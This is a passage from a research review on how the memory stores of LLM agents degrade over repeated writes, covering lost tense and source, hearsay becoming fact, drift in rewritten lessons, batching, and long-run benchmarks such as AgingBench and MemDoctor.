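Panthi and colleagues chose three models and the main analysis before collecting data. In 210 of 381 usable pairs, the model changed "is working" to the plain present and left the matched statement alone. Across all 11 models they tested, this happened 722 times and the reverse never happened. The researchers used fixed rules to label the notes by their wording. Two of them also labelled 64 notes without knowing which version each came from. One agreed with the rules on 60 notes and the other on 58.

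Released memory systems did the same. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the writer, Mem0 flattened 49 of 128 temporary statements, Graphiti 47 of 95, and Letta 62 of 90. Mem0 also dropped "for now" from 91 of 128 notes, usually keeping only a date. With Gemini 3 Flash as the writer, Mem0 flattened 15 of 128, so the rate depends heavily on the writer model.

The benchmark's sentences are synthetic and share a few templates, which may inflate the rates. On statements from real chats and existing benchmarks, the three main models flattened five to nine of about 28 examples that had no other sign of time, or roughly a fifth to a third. In the main test, they flattened more than half.

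The change affects some later decisions. In one test, a model could act on a stored fact or first ask the user to confirm it. GLM-5.2 acted without asking on 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes. The difference was smaller for Gemini 3 Flash and reversed for Kimi K2.6, and the verb made no difference for several other models. Panthi and colleagues did not measure whether acting without asking led to mistakes.

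Instructions to preserve tense also had mixed results, eliminating the loss for two models and worsening it for two others. Keeping the user's words was more reliable. DeepSeek V4 Flash flattened 99 of 120 statements in free-text notes, but when Panthi and colleagues gave it a form with a field for the original wording, it preserved the wording every time.

### Hearsay that becomes fact

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, examines a more serious loss, in which a tentative remark becomes a plain statement. In the clearest example, Zep was given "rumor has it" that someone was promoted to admin, and it stored the promotion as a fact for 11 of 12 people. When the remark was that someone was "probably an admin", it stored no such fact for any of the 12. Zep also kept the original remark, but a later search could return the plain statement.

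Kwon's headline result is weaker evidence. Mem0 and LangMem each turned all five versions of a remark about Alice's promotion into a firm record, but none of the five expresses any doubt. One says, in the middle of a chat about a coffee machine, that "Alice made admin last Friday". Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", which is a fair record of that remark, though it omits who said so and that nobody checked.

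The wording of a stored memory affects how models act on it. Kwon gave five models a false note about Alice's clearance and asked them to decide on access requests. With a note worded as flat fact, that Alice's clearance was admin, all five wrongly granted 81% of requests. With "probably" in the note, two models granted none and the others granted between 24% and 40%. "Reportedly" gave almost no protection, since four of the five models still granted 81%. Kwon built the scenarios so that the right decision was known in advance, so no model judge was needed, but the percentages depend on the chosen mix of requests.

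Another of Kwon's tests bears on delayed consolidation. Mem0 and LangMem each received whole sessions in which the user mentions Alice's promotion early on. When the user later said in the same session that the promotion had been revoked, both systems stored the correction, and the agent granted none of the 16 test requests. When the revocation happened outside the conversation, both systems kept the promotion, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

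So a writer that receives a remark and its correction together can reconcile them, as the argument for a buffer assumes. But the test is small, and Kwon did not compare the result with writing after every turn, which might have recorded the same corrections through ordinary updates.

### Who said it

An entry can also lose its source. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the term "authority collapse" for cases where this loss makes a claim seem to justify actions that its source would not justify. In one example, an agent looks up an airline's cancellation policy, and the result includes a third-party report that the user's home city is Asterhaven. The user never confirms this. One model stored "The user's home city is Asterhaven", which a later agent could use to fill in a form.

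Zhan and colleagues' benchmark has 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. In one conversation of each pair, a tool or the assistant introduces a claim, and in the other, the user states it. They tested seven models with seven sets of memory-writing instructions, several of which they adapted from Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta. They did not run the actual products.

When the user hadn't made a claim, the writers stored it without the necessary qualification in 17.8% of cases, stored it with the qualification in 8.2%, and stored nothing in the other 74.0%. About two-thirds of the stored claims had therefore lost the information about where they came from. This problem appeared in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, and the remaining combination stored none of the 350 claims.

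Low rates could therefore be due more to omitted claims than to careful attribution. When Zhan and colleagues marked the claim as something the writer had to store, the share stored without its proper source rose to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve who said what reduced this to 9.9%. The writers also omitted legitimate information, storing only 61.5% of users' own claims.

Once the source was gone, later agents could not tell whether the user had made the claim. They acted on it in 50.3% of cases where the user hadn't made it and 49.4% of cases where the user had.

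GPT-5.6 Luna labelled all the stored memories. A second model rechecked 8,686 cases, chosen to include many difficult ones, and agreed on 85%. A third model judged the disagreements, and using the majority label changed the main rate only from 17.8% to 18.0%. The rate is therefore unlikely to depend on one model's quirks, but all three language models may make the same mistakes.

### What fewer writes would leave behind

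If an agent wrote 500 entries, about 100 would be unsupported from the start at the rate DerivAudit found. Writing less often could prevent later rewrites from making these unsupported entries worse, but it would not repair them.

Waiting can reduce these errors only if it makes the first write better. Kwon's sessions suggest it might, because a writer with more of the conversation can see corrections. But Liu and Zhao's results suggest waiting could make the first write worse, because a buffer that holds a whole topic contains more related details that a model could wrongly join, such as two instruments and one length of time. Their controlled test concerned checkers, and writers may behave differently. None of these audits gave the same writer the same conversation in batches of different sizes, so they can't show which effect is larger.

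Audits of single writes also can't show how a store changes over months. An audit counts each write once, but an agent might later correct a bad entry, delete it, never retrieve it, or base ten more entries on it. If one write in five is unsupported, the share of bad entries in the store could stay near one in five, fall as users correct the agent, or rise as new entries build on old mistakes.

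## Experiments that rewrite the same memory many times

Researchers test how repeated writes change a memory by having a model rewrite it many times and comparing the versions with the original. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran a very simple version of this test in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They had small models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times, with each round starting from the output of the last.

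One original text was a news item about a lorry driver who was fined because slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation into Thai and back, a bus was fined instead, and the currency had changed to dollars. After 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation because a rock hit it. Nobody had asked the model to shorten or generalise the text, so these errors came from rewriting alone.

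The speed of the loss depended on the task. With Llama 3.1 8B and news articles, factual accuracy fell more than four times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. Stricter instructions and making sampling less random also slowed the loss. Current models would almost certainly translate better than the 2023 and 2024 models in this test. But updating notes is harder than translating, because an agent also has to fit in new information and decide what to drop.

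### Nineteen puzzles the model could already solve

The most thorough test of repeated updating is *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, which Dylan Zhang and colleagues released in May 2026 and later revised. It studies agents that carry out tasks rather than chat. After a task, the agent writes lessons about how to do it, which it reads before later tasks.

The most controlled experiments use puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the model must write a program that makes the same change to a new grid. The researchers generated the puzzles from six families, which determine the shapes to change (the largest, for instance, or those inside a frame), and seven operations, such as recolouring or mirroring a shape. They therefore know which puzzles belong together.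 They can also give the model correct solutions to write its lessons from, which rules out incorrect solutions as the cause of bad lessons.

The experiment compared two ways of building a memory from the same puzzles. In the one-pass condition, the model saw all the puzzles and solutions together before writing its lessons. In the streamed condition, it saw one puzzle at a time and updated the memory after each.

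The best-known result comes from 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. After ten rounds of streamed updates on those same puzzles, it solved only 10 of them (52.6%). The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate on these puzzles, but the body and main figure give it as the approximate success rate. With the one-pass memory, the main figure shows GPT-5.4 solving 100% of the puzzles, while an appendix reports 18 of 19. The one-pass memory held up even after 50 rounds of refreshing, so many rewrites did little harm when the model had all the solutions in front of it each time.

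That was a single run, and it exaggerates the difference. When Dylan Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.0% with the one-pass memory and 55.8% with the streamed one. The 14-point gap is about twice the typical variation between runs, so streaming seems worse, but the one-pass memory also hurt performance. Some of the fall from 100% may be due to chance, since the researchers picked these puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them, and it might not have solved all 19 on another try without memory.

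A larger set of 33 puzzles avoids much of this problem, because its baseline is an average over ten runs.

| Memory | Average accuracy (%) | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 33 |
| After 1 round of updates | 55.1 | 22 |
| After 10 rounds of updates | 38.5 | 20 |

After one round, the memory had barely changed GPT-5.4's average, but it made the model fail 11 of the puzzles every time. The model must have improved on the other 22 to compensate, and judging by the figures, it solved them about 83% of the time. By round ten, even on the puzzles it still sometimes solved, it succeeded only about 64% of the time.

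### What the memories turned into

The stored lessons show how this happens. In one run, GPT-5-mini rewrote a lesson from a single puzzle, "recolor the largest object", 50 times. In the first version, the instruction was to compute some measure of each object, with "max size" as an example. By the fiftieth, it was to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute". The lesson was still true, but it no longer mentioned size, the only useful detail.

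In another run, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles from all six families ten times, updating its memory after each puzzle. At the end, the memory held a single lesson, which was to find a frame, delete everything outside it and hollow out what was left. The model then attempted a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. Without the memory, it wrote a program that passed all ten test grids, but with the memory, its program looked for a frame, deleted everything and passed none.

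Memory also degraded in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. GPT-5.4 wrote ten good lessons from 768 records of successful attempts, and the much weaker GPT-5-nano then rewrote the whole memory 200 times, seeing six more records each time. A solver based on Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 chores with the original lessons, 22 with the final ones, and 19 with no memory. An early version included the advice that cooling or cleaning an object usually takes fewer steps than heating it, but the final version did not. Two of the 38 final entries were identical, and several were instructions to always light the target with a desk lamp, which matters in only one of the six kinds of chore.

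This is drift, much like the timing errors that built up in DerivAudit's four rounds, although those entries were about people and events.

### Which part of an update does the damage

A streamed update can go wrong in three ways. The model may lose information when it first turns a puzzle into a lesson. Earlier lessons may mislead it while it writes the next one. It may also damage old lessons when it edits them. Dylan Zhang and colleagues separated these causes by streaming the same 400 puzzles in the same order while restricting what the model could see and do. They then tested GPT-5.4 on 50 unseen puzzles from the same families. It solved 38.6% with no memory.

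| Rule for updates | Sees old entries | May edit | May delete | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | yes | yes | yes | 43.2 |
| Append-only | yes | no | no | 50.0 |
| Add and delete | yes | no | yes | 64.0 |
| Append-only, old entries hidden | no | no | no | 70.0 |
| Raw records kept, no lessons written | – | – | – | 76.6 |

The default and the add-and-delete rule differ only in whether the model may edit, so comparing them isolates the effect of editing. Forbidding edits raised accuracy by 20.8 points. The append-only rule gained 6.8 points over the default, probably because it also stopped the model from removing bad lessons.

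The two append-only agents differ only in whether the model can see its old entries while it writes new ones. Hiding the old entries raised accuracy by 20 points, so they can lower accuracy even if the model never edits them. If the memory already contains a mistaken rule about frames, the model may interpret the next puzzle as another example of that rule.

The first write may have lowered accuracy mainly by removing the working program code found in the raw records. Accuracy with those records was 6.6 points higher than with the hidden-store agent. When the researchers kept the records in ordinary language instead, accuracy was 70.4%, practically the same as with the lessons.

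The researchers call in-place rewriting "the most damaging single step", but its measured effect is the same size as that of seeing old entries, and neither estimate is precise, so it's safer to conclude that both matter. The figures for the default and the raw records are averages over ten runs, but the other three have no error bars, and each test puzzle changes a score by two points.

Hiding the store is also impractical, because an agent that can't see its old notes can't detect when it is repeating itself. In batches of eight, the hidden-store agent accumulated almost five times as many entries as the agent that could see its notes, and eventually exceeded the context window.

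### Fewer and larger updates

Dylan Zhang and colleagues also varied how many puzzles the model received before each update. This is the closest their study comes to testing delayed consolidation. Over 400 puzzles, the model makes 400 updates if it receives them one at a time, 50 if it receives them in batches of eight, and about 13 in batches of 32. The table shows accuracy after all 400 puzzles. In the "forced" rows, the model had to turn every batch into lessons. In the "optional" row, it could also keep raw examples.

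| Rule for updates | 1 puzzle per update | 8 puzzles | 32 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (edits allowed), forced | 43.2 | 47.8 | 59.0 |
| Default (edits allowed), optional | 49.0 | 39.8 | 55.4 |
| Append-only, forced | 50.0 | 56.0 | – |
| Add and delete, forced | 64.0 | 66.0 | – |

For the agent that had to consolidate and could edit, updating in batches of 32 closed almost half the gap between updating after every puzzle and keeping the raw records. Batches of eight helped much less, and they were worse than no batching when consolidation was optional, so a short delay may not help.

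The last row matters more for the proposed remedy. An agent that updated after every puzzle but couldn't edit scored 64.0%, higher than the agent that edited in batches of 32. Without edits, moving to batches of eight added only two points. This suggests that batching helps mainly by reducing the number of edits, and that an agent can get much of that benefit by not editing at all. The add-and-delete results lack error bars, so the exact ranking could change, but a gap of about 20 points from the default at both batch sizes is unlikely to be due to chance.

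The damage also didn't accelerate, contrary to Colaco and Lahjouji's prediction. With forced updates after every puzzle, accuracy fell from 51.8% after 100 puzzles to 41.0% after 200, and was slightly higher, at 43.2%, after 400.

Larger batches probably also help by showing the model more puzzles that belong together. When consolidation was optional, the model turned 74 of the 400 examples into lessons with batches of eight, and 183 with batches of 32. The contents of a batch also matter. In the household chores, building a separate memory for each type of chore worked better than building one from all types. When the records arrived in a stream, batches that mixed types ruined the memory faster than batches of a single type. These results favour ending a batch at a topic boundary, so that the model writes about one subject at a time.

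But the agent has to recognise what belongs together, which can take a long time. In one run, a model managing its own store of raw examples needed 71 updates, covering 568 puzzles, before the store included all six families. A model that had to write lessons from each batch of eight puzzles often merged different families before it had seen enough to tell them apart. Conversation topics are probably easier to distinguish, because discussions of moving house and of a tax form share few words, whereas puzzles with different rules can look alike.

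### Stronger agents and other memory systems

To test whether a better model might manage its memory better, Dylan Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control over their notes, including the ability to inspect, revise and delete entries. Each model ran at maximum reasoning effort in OpenCode, an open-source program for coding agents. The table gives the percentage of 50 puzzles solved.

| Backbone | No memory | Best score reached | Step at which it peaked | After 400 steps |
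|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 128 | 18 |

All four models improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up worse than with no memory, GLM 5.2 ended where it started, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept part of its gain. GPT-5.5 had the least room to improve because it already solved most of the puzzles, and its peak was only one puzzle above its starting score.

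Seven published memory systems showed similar declines, including three that developers use for conversational agents. Depending on the task and backbone model, Mem0 lost between 2.6 and 20 points from its peak, Letta between 0.9 and 14, and LangMem between 0 and 21. This is weaker evidence than the repeated puzzle runs because a system's final score can't be higher than its peak, so random variation alone would produce some decline.

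They also ruled out two simpler explanations. Prompt length doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, because padding the prompt with unsolved puzzles up to about 790,000 tokens lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by less than four points. Bad instructions to the solver don't fully explain it either. An automatic search for a better prompt raised accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the prompt it found worked partly by telling the model to treat its memory as "a tentative hint".

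Leaving past experience unmerged often worked best. On the household chores, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 52% of the time without memory, and between 57% and 75% with three systems that merge experience into lessons. It succeeded 91% of the time when its prompt contained a separate summary of every past attempt. A model wrote each summary from a single attempt and never merged or revised it. On other tasks, merged lessons sometimes worked better. Raw histories also grow without limit, and the researchers accept that an agent will eventually have to condense them.

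### Writing each note from the full record

In November 2026, Liu tested whether agents do better when they write every note from the raw record (*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, 2026). Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to work out that some lamps show how to set the dials and that pressing the first button starts a countdown. Each attempt earns zero to five marks.

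An agent usually reaches the goal if it receives the designer's 300-character statement of the rules, but almost always fails if it knows nothing. A note of that length can therefore hold everything an agent needs.

Liu arranged eight attempts at each world in four ways. In the basic chain, each agent reads only a 300-character note from its predecessor, plays once, and writes a note for its successor. In the second, the agent still plays from a short note, but it can read the full record of every earlier attempt when it writes its own. In the third, agents pass on the records themselves instead of notes. In the fourth, a single agent plays all eight attempts and remembers everything. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average marks in attempts five to eight on the ten worlds where the basic chain lowered its marks most.

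| What the player has from earlier attempts | What the note's writer can read | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| 300-character note | Previous note and own attempt | 1.65 |
| 300-character note | Records of all attempts so far | 3.47 |
| Full records | – | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all attempts | – | 4.24 |

The basic chain scored 2.59 marks lower than the single agent. Letting the writer read the records recovered 1.82 of those marks, or 70%, without making the notes longer. The recovery was 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which was less able to condense a full record. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a new agent with the full records did as well as one that had played every attempt, so replacing the agent did not itself lower the score.

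These ten worlds overstate the size of the problem because Liu selected them for their large losses. Over all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.64 marks in the basic chain, and access to the records still recovered 0.39 marks, about 60% of the loss.

Better instructions were not a substitute for the record. Liu asked GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the old note instead of writing a new one, or to list what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open. Neither instruction raised its score by more than 0.33 marks. Longer notes of 1,500 characters did help, bringing the basic chain to 3.83 marks, probably because they had room for observations that nobody could explain yet.

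This loss differs somewhat from drift because, in Liu's account, most of the missing rules had never been in the notes. No single attempt was enough to reveal them, and agents left out the clues, not knowing they mattered. Something similar would happen in a conversation if a user cancelled plans on three Fridays in three different months. Each summary might reasonably omit the cancellation, and the agent would never notice the pattern. A buffer that the agent empties after each topic wouldn't help, since it would never hold all three remarks at once.

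When a rule was correct in one GPT-6.1 Sol note, it was also correct in the next note 89% of the time. If each of seven handovers independently kept 89% of the correct rules, only 44% would reach the last note, unless later agents rediscovered some of the lost ones. Some of the apparent loss may come from grading errors, because the two models that graded the notes agreed on only 91% of judgements.

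### From puzzles to conversations

None of these agents was chatting with a person, so the results may not all carry over to dialogue agents. The finding most likely to carry over is that a model loses details and conditions when it rewrites a note without access to the source. This happened with translated news, puzzle lessons and advice about chores, and it doesn't depend on the kind of task. The advantage of writing from the full record should carry over for the same reason.

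The size of the losses probably won't carry over to conversational agents. Much of the damage in the puzzles came from overgeneralising, as when a lesson about frames displaced everything else. A conversational agent mostly needs to store particular facts, so it has less reason to turn "User is moving to Porto" into a general rule. It also usually retrieves a few relevant entries, whereas Dylan Zhang and colleagues put the whole memory into every prompt. Memory is also less likely to be worse than no memory in a conversation, because GPT-5.4 could solve the puzzles by itself, but no model can work out where a user is moving without being told.

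Forbidding edits may also help less in conversations than in puzzles. A puzzle's rules never change, so an old lesson stays correct unless a rewrite corrupts it. But people change their plans, and an append-only store would keep both the Lisbon and Porto entries. An agent that could delete the Lisbon entry would avoid this, so the add-and-delete rule looks more promising for conversations than the append-only rule.

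Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested something closer to a real conversation. They wrote an 88-turn discussion of a software project that mentioned 20 unusual decisions once each, such as retrying a failed request seven times instead of the usual three. Claude then summarised the conversation, more work followed, and Claude summarised the result again. It kept 91% of the decisions after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three, averaged over five runs. When Claude lost a decision, it used the ordinary default without indicating that anything was missing, so a user who had asked for seven retries would get three.

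But the text also became more compressed each time, from 9-fold after the first round to 31-fold after the third, so the test can't separate the effect of repeated summarising from the effect of a shorter summary. The researchers' tests of a single summary don't resolve this, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still answer 40% of questions about a list of drug facts after 37-fold compression in one test, but none after fivefold compression in another. Zahn and Chana propose their own database of separate facts as the alternative, so they have an interest in showing that summaries fail.

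According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the commercial coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI all replace a full context with a summary and later build the next summary on top of it. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how this affects an agent's instructions. They had agents recreate existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. About half the loss therefore came in the first round, whereas most of the project decisions in Zahn and Chana's experiment survived their first round.

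For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with million-token context windows, task scores barely changed with how early, and therefore how often, the agent summarised, even though it lost rules in the process. The researchers attribute this to the agent's work remaining in files it can reread, while the rules exist only in the conversation. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries were about six times as likely to drop instructions about how to work and what to leave alone as they were to drop descriptions of what to build. Those instructions resemble what a person tells an assistant in passing and expects it to remember.

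Salle and colleagues also tried saving the full history to a file before each summary and telling the agent where to find it. No model's task score rose by more than the margin of error, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one of the three benchmarks. They didn't report whether the file helped agents recover any of the forgotten rules. In Liu's chains, the writer was given the full record, whereas these agents had to look it up, and an agent that has forgotten a rule has no particular reason to look for it.

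## Simulated deployments over dozens to hundreds of sessions

In a simulated deployment, a complete agent works through a long series of conversations, writing to its memory store, while researchers test it at intervals. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark for such tests. The paper reports more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions, covering ten memory systems, six models and six scenarios.

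Each scenario has an invented user, such as a project manager or someone tracking a budget and a diet. The researchers adapted ordinary conversations from LongMemEval and planted remarks in them. In one conversation, the user asks for help booking a library study room and gives their membership number, 46912. In later sessions, the user mentions an uncle's number and a cousin's. Other planted remarks change a fact many times, or split it into two parts that the agent must combine, such as the name of the user's budgeting app and the name of the bank it works with.

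The main runs last 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens. The user states all the fixed facts in the first eight sessions, and the agent answers questions about them at ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50. Fixed rules rather than a judge model mark the answers. GPT-6 Sol answered 99% of the questions correctly when it could read the whole history, so nearly all of them are answerable.

### Four kinds of decline

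AgingBench divides the damage into four kinds and measures each separately.

Compression is the loss of facts from the store, either at the first write or in later rewrites, and is measured by the share of fixed facts missing at session 50. Interference occurs when the agent no longer answers correctly about a fact that is still stored, usually because similar entries have accumulated. It is measured by the fall in accuracy on stored facts between sessions 8 and 50. Revision covers facts that change, and is measured by the share for which the agent gives a version other than the current one at session 50. These errors are mostly staleness in the sense used so far.

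Maintenance damage comes from work on the agent itself. To measure this, the researchers replace the model that writes to the store at session 30 and leave the model that answers questions unchanged. They then count how many more facts are missing at session 50 than in an identical run without the replacement.

The table gives results for seven of the ten systems with GPT-6 Luna. Lower numbers are better, and a negative number means the replacement saved facts.

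| System | What it does with new dialogue | Compression (%) | Interference (points) | Revision (%) | Maintenance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Keeps every exchange unedited | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| MemoryOS | Files exchanges, adds summaries and a profile | 0 | 22 | 85 | 0 |
| Mem0 | Extracts facts after each exchange | 8 | 18 | 35 | 1 |
| SimpleMem | Extracts facts from a window of dialogue | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
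| Self-managed | Edits separate notes after each session | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Summarize | Rewrites one summary after each session | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| Consolidating | Keeps the latest session, summarises older ones | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |

The systems that rewrite a single summary lose by far the most facts. Summarize lost 56%. If all of that loss had occurred in the 42 rewrites after session 8, each rewrite would have lost about 2% of the remaining facts, the rate used in the earlier illustration of compounding losses. The true rate is probably lower, because some facts were already gone by session 8.

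Naive RAG, by contrast, never loses anything, but its accuracy on fixed facts still falls by 37 points because its searches increasingly return other people's membership numbers and favourite brands. With GPT-4o mini, the agent rarely abstained and increasingly gave somebody else's value. It was instructed to answer with only a name or number, which probably made it less likely to abstain.

A better model helped much more when it wrote the memory itself than when it only read search results. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-6 Luna raised accuracy on fixed facts at session 50 from 19% to 87% for the self-managed notebook, but only from 58% to 62% for Naive RAG. GPT-6 Luna reached 94% when it had the full history and no memory system. For conversations of this length, a current model may therefore not need a memory store, except to save money.

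Some questions were hard even with the full history in context. In the 200-session runs, Zhu, Ro and colleagues asked how many versions of a changing fact there had been so far. With that history, GPT-6 Luna was right 92% of the time after six versions and 6% after thirty, although it still named the current version 83% of the time.

Replacing the model that writes the notebook could increase or reduce the loss of facts. The share of facts lost rose by 18 points when GPT-4o mini took over from GPT-6 Luna, and fell by 21 points when GPT-6 Luna took over from GPT-4o mini. But a newer model isn't always safer. With the Consolidating system, Claude Haiku 5.5 loses more facts than Claude Haiku 4.5, and switching from the older model to the newer one raised the share lost by 64 points.

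### A system with a one-session buffer

The Consolidating system comes closest to the proposed remedy. It keeps the latest session word for word, in something like a buffer, and merges it into the summary only when the next session arrives. Summarize uses the same prompt and length limit but merges each session immediately.

Delaying consolidation didn't preserve more facts. With GPT-6 Luna, the Consolidating system lost 97% of facts, compared with 56% for Summarize. The losses were 88% and 60% with Claude Haiku 5.5, and 30% and 22% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Both systems lost 88% with GPT-4o mini.

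This is weak evidence against buffers in general, because the system delays its writes without making many fewer of them. It presumably still rewrites the summary almost every session, so a fact from session 4 goes through nearly as many rewrites as it would under Summarize. By session 50, that fact has long since left the buffer. The comparison suggests that a delay alone does not protect a fact after the delay ends. Any lasting benefit would have to come from merging several sessions at once or merging them more carefully.

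With GPT-6 Luna, the four systems that write from a whole session or a window of dialogue gave outdated answers for 4% to 13% of changing facts, compared with 35% to 85% for the six that store one turn or exchange at a time. Overwriting old notes is a more likely explanation for this gap than batching. Three of the first four systems, the notebook and the two summaries, show the model its old notes and let it replace them, while most of the other six keep every version. The planted changes also came about two sessions apart, so a single session would rarely contain both the old value and the new one. The gap is less clear with other models. With Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, Mem0 gave fewer outdated answers than Summarize.

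### Finding the faulty step

A wrong answer can come from writing, retrieval or the final reading of the evidence. To find out which, Zhu, Ro and colleagues ask the same question under three conditions. First, the agent runs normally. Next, they replace its search with a perfect one, which returns every stored entry that mentions the right answer or a competing one. Finally, they bypass the store and give the model the original remarks. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the accuracies under these conditions, then

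retrieval error = A₂ − A₁

writing error = A₃ − A₂

reading error = 1 − A₃

Retrieval, writing and reading errors add up to the agent's total error rate, 1 − A₁. Suppose an agent answers 60% of questions correctly in normal use, 75% with perfect search and 98% when given the original remarks. Retrieval accounts for 15 percentage points of error, writing for 23 and reading for 2. Systems that place their whole memory in the prompt have no search to replace, so the researchers instead check whether the answer appears anywhere in that text.

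In one case, the user's budgeting app is PennyTrack, which works with ZephyrBank, while an acquaintance named Alex uses CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. At session 50, six of seven systems gave StarlingBank as the bank that the user's app works with. Three of the six (Naive RAG, LightMem and MemoryOS) answered correctly with perfect search. The other three (Mem0, Summarize and Consolidating) answered correctly only when given the original remarks.

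The problem is visible in Mem0's store, where one entry reads "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without saying what "it" is, and no entry connects ZephyrBank with PennyTrack. With a buffer, the writer has the whole conversation and can tell what "it" refers to, but details can still be lost. Summarize and Consolidating both write from whole sessions, and neither had ZephyrBank in its memory by session 50. Only the self-managed notebook kept both apps with their owners and banks.

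Reading errors were at most 3% when the model received only the original remarks. When the same remarks were mixed into the agent's usual context, the model failed on 20% of questions at session 50 with Mem0's entries, 13% with Summarize's and 2% with Naive RAG's. Poorly written memories can therefore mislead a model even when the correct evidence is also in the context.

### The brand at the end of the summary

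An example from the lifestyle scenario shows how a summary can lose a fact without the model ever distorting it. In session 4, the user asks for help with a shopping list and mentions being loyal to the skincare brand VelvetEssence. The user never mentions this again, though a neighbour, a college roommate and a colleague also have favourite cosmetics brands.

Summarize, running on GPT-6 Luna, recorded the brand correctly. The wording of that line hardly changed across rewrites, but the model kept adding material ahead of it. At session 8, the brand appeared at word 136 of the 340-word summary (40% of the way through). By session 30, it was at word 1,164 of 1,255 (93%).

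The system limits the summary to about 2% of the history's length. If a new version is more than 10% over the limit, the model tries once to shorten it, and then the program cuts off the end. Every rewrite from session 31 to session 35 was still too long, and the program cut 159 to 630 words from each. By session 35, the summary no longer mentioned VelvetEssence. The agent then said that the brand wasn't specified, and at session 45 it named a different brand, PrismAura.

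The prompt already included an instruction to preserve everything about the user's preferred brands, so better instructions of that kind wouldn't have saved the line. Merging every five sessions would have reduced the number of cuts, but the limit would have been just as tight, and one cut was enough to remove the line. Putting long-standing facts first, or storing them as separate entries, would have addressed the cause more directly.

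The self-managed notebook written by GPT-4o mini lost the same brand in a different way. The first note recorded VelvetEssence as a store, which is contamination by misfiling. From session 12, the agent answered with the neighbour's brand because the neighbour's note was the only one that mentioned cosmetics. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. At each of the last three checkpoints, the agent gave the roommate's brand.

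### Which declines a buffer could prevent

None of these systems combines write isolation with merging at topic boundaries, so what AgingBench implies about the remedy is a matter of inference.

With GPT-6 Luna, the notebook lost only 9% of the facts, compared with 56% for the summary, even though both systems wrote after every session. This is probably because each write to the notebook could alter less text. A buffer might also reduce compression, since an agent that merges less often rewrites its old memories less often, but editing separate notes may bring much of that benefit without any wait.

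Interference would mostly remain, because a buffer doesn't stop a search from returning the cousin's library number. Even naive RAG, which keeps a perfect record and rewrites nothing, has this problem. Sorting memories by person or topic might help, but an agent can do that without delaying its writes.

Most revision errors would also remain, because a buffer can only handle changes that arrive before the merge. In AgingBench, the changes are sessions apart, as changes of job or address usually are in real life.

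A buffer can postpone maintenance losses but can't prevent them, because the new model will do the later merges whether they come every session or every tenth. GAM, which uses a buffer, also becomes less accurate over the 27 sessions of one of its own tests.

### What happens to an error once it is stored

Audits of single writes did not show whether an agent later corrects its bad entries. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting errors in the memory of an assistant that handles text and images. For questions the assistant answered correctly, they changed the relevant entry to a plausible wrong value and ran the rest of the conversation, including every later merge. To separate the effect of the error from ordinary randomness between runs, they ran it again with a harmless edit that only reordered the sentences of the same entry.

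After 133 such distortions, the assistant answered 45% of the questions wrongly, compared with 2% after the harmless edits. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the distortions were still in memory. Later merges had repaired or removed the rest. In 97% of the wrong answers, the assistant quoted the corrupted entry as its evidence.

A distortion raised the failure rate by 68 points when no other entry or image could answer the question, but by only 10 points when one could. This is another reason to keep the raw record, provided that the agent searches it along with its notes. An agent that merges its buffer into one entry and then deletes the buffer loses this backup.

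The assistant also missed most distortions in its own memory. When Jiang and colleagues asked it to check its memory without telling it that an answer was wrong, it found no problem in two-thirds of these cases, because the answer matched the memory entry. They planted one error at a time. The model they tested, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, is open and fairly small, so a stronger one might notice more.

They also traced the natural failures of a smaller version of the system. Of the 394 failures they could assign to a step, 38% began in answering, 34% in retrieval, 18% in writing and 10% in updating. If a buffer mainly affects writing and updating, it could have prevented at most 28% of these failures. The small model probably inflates the share that began in answering.

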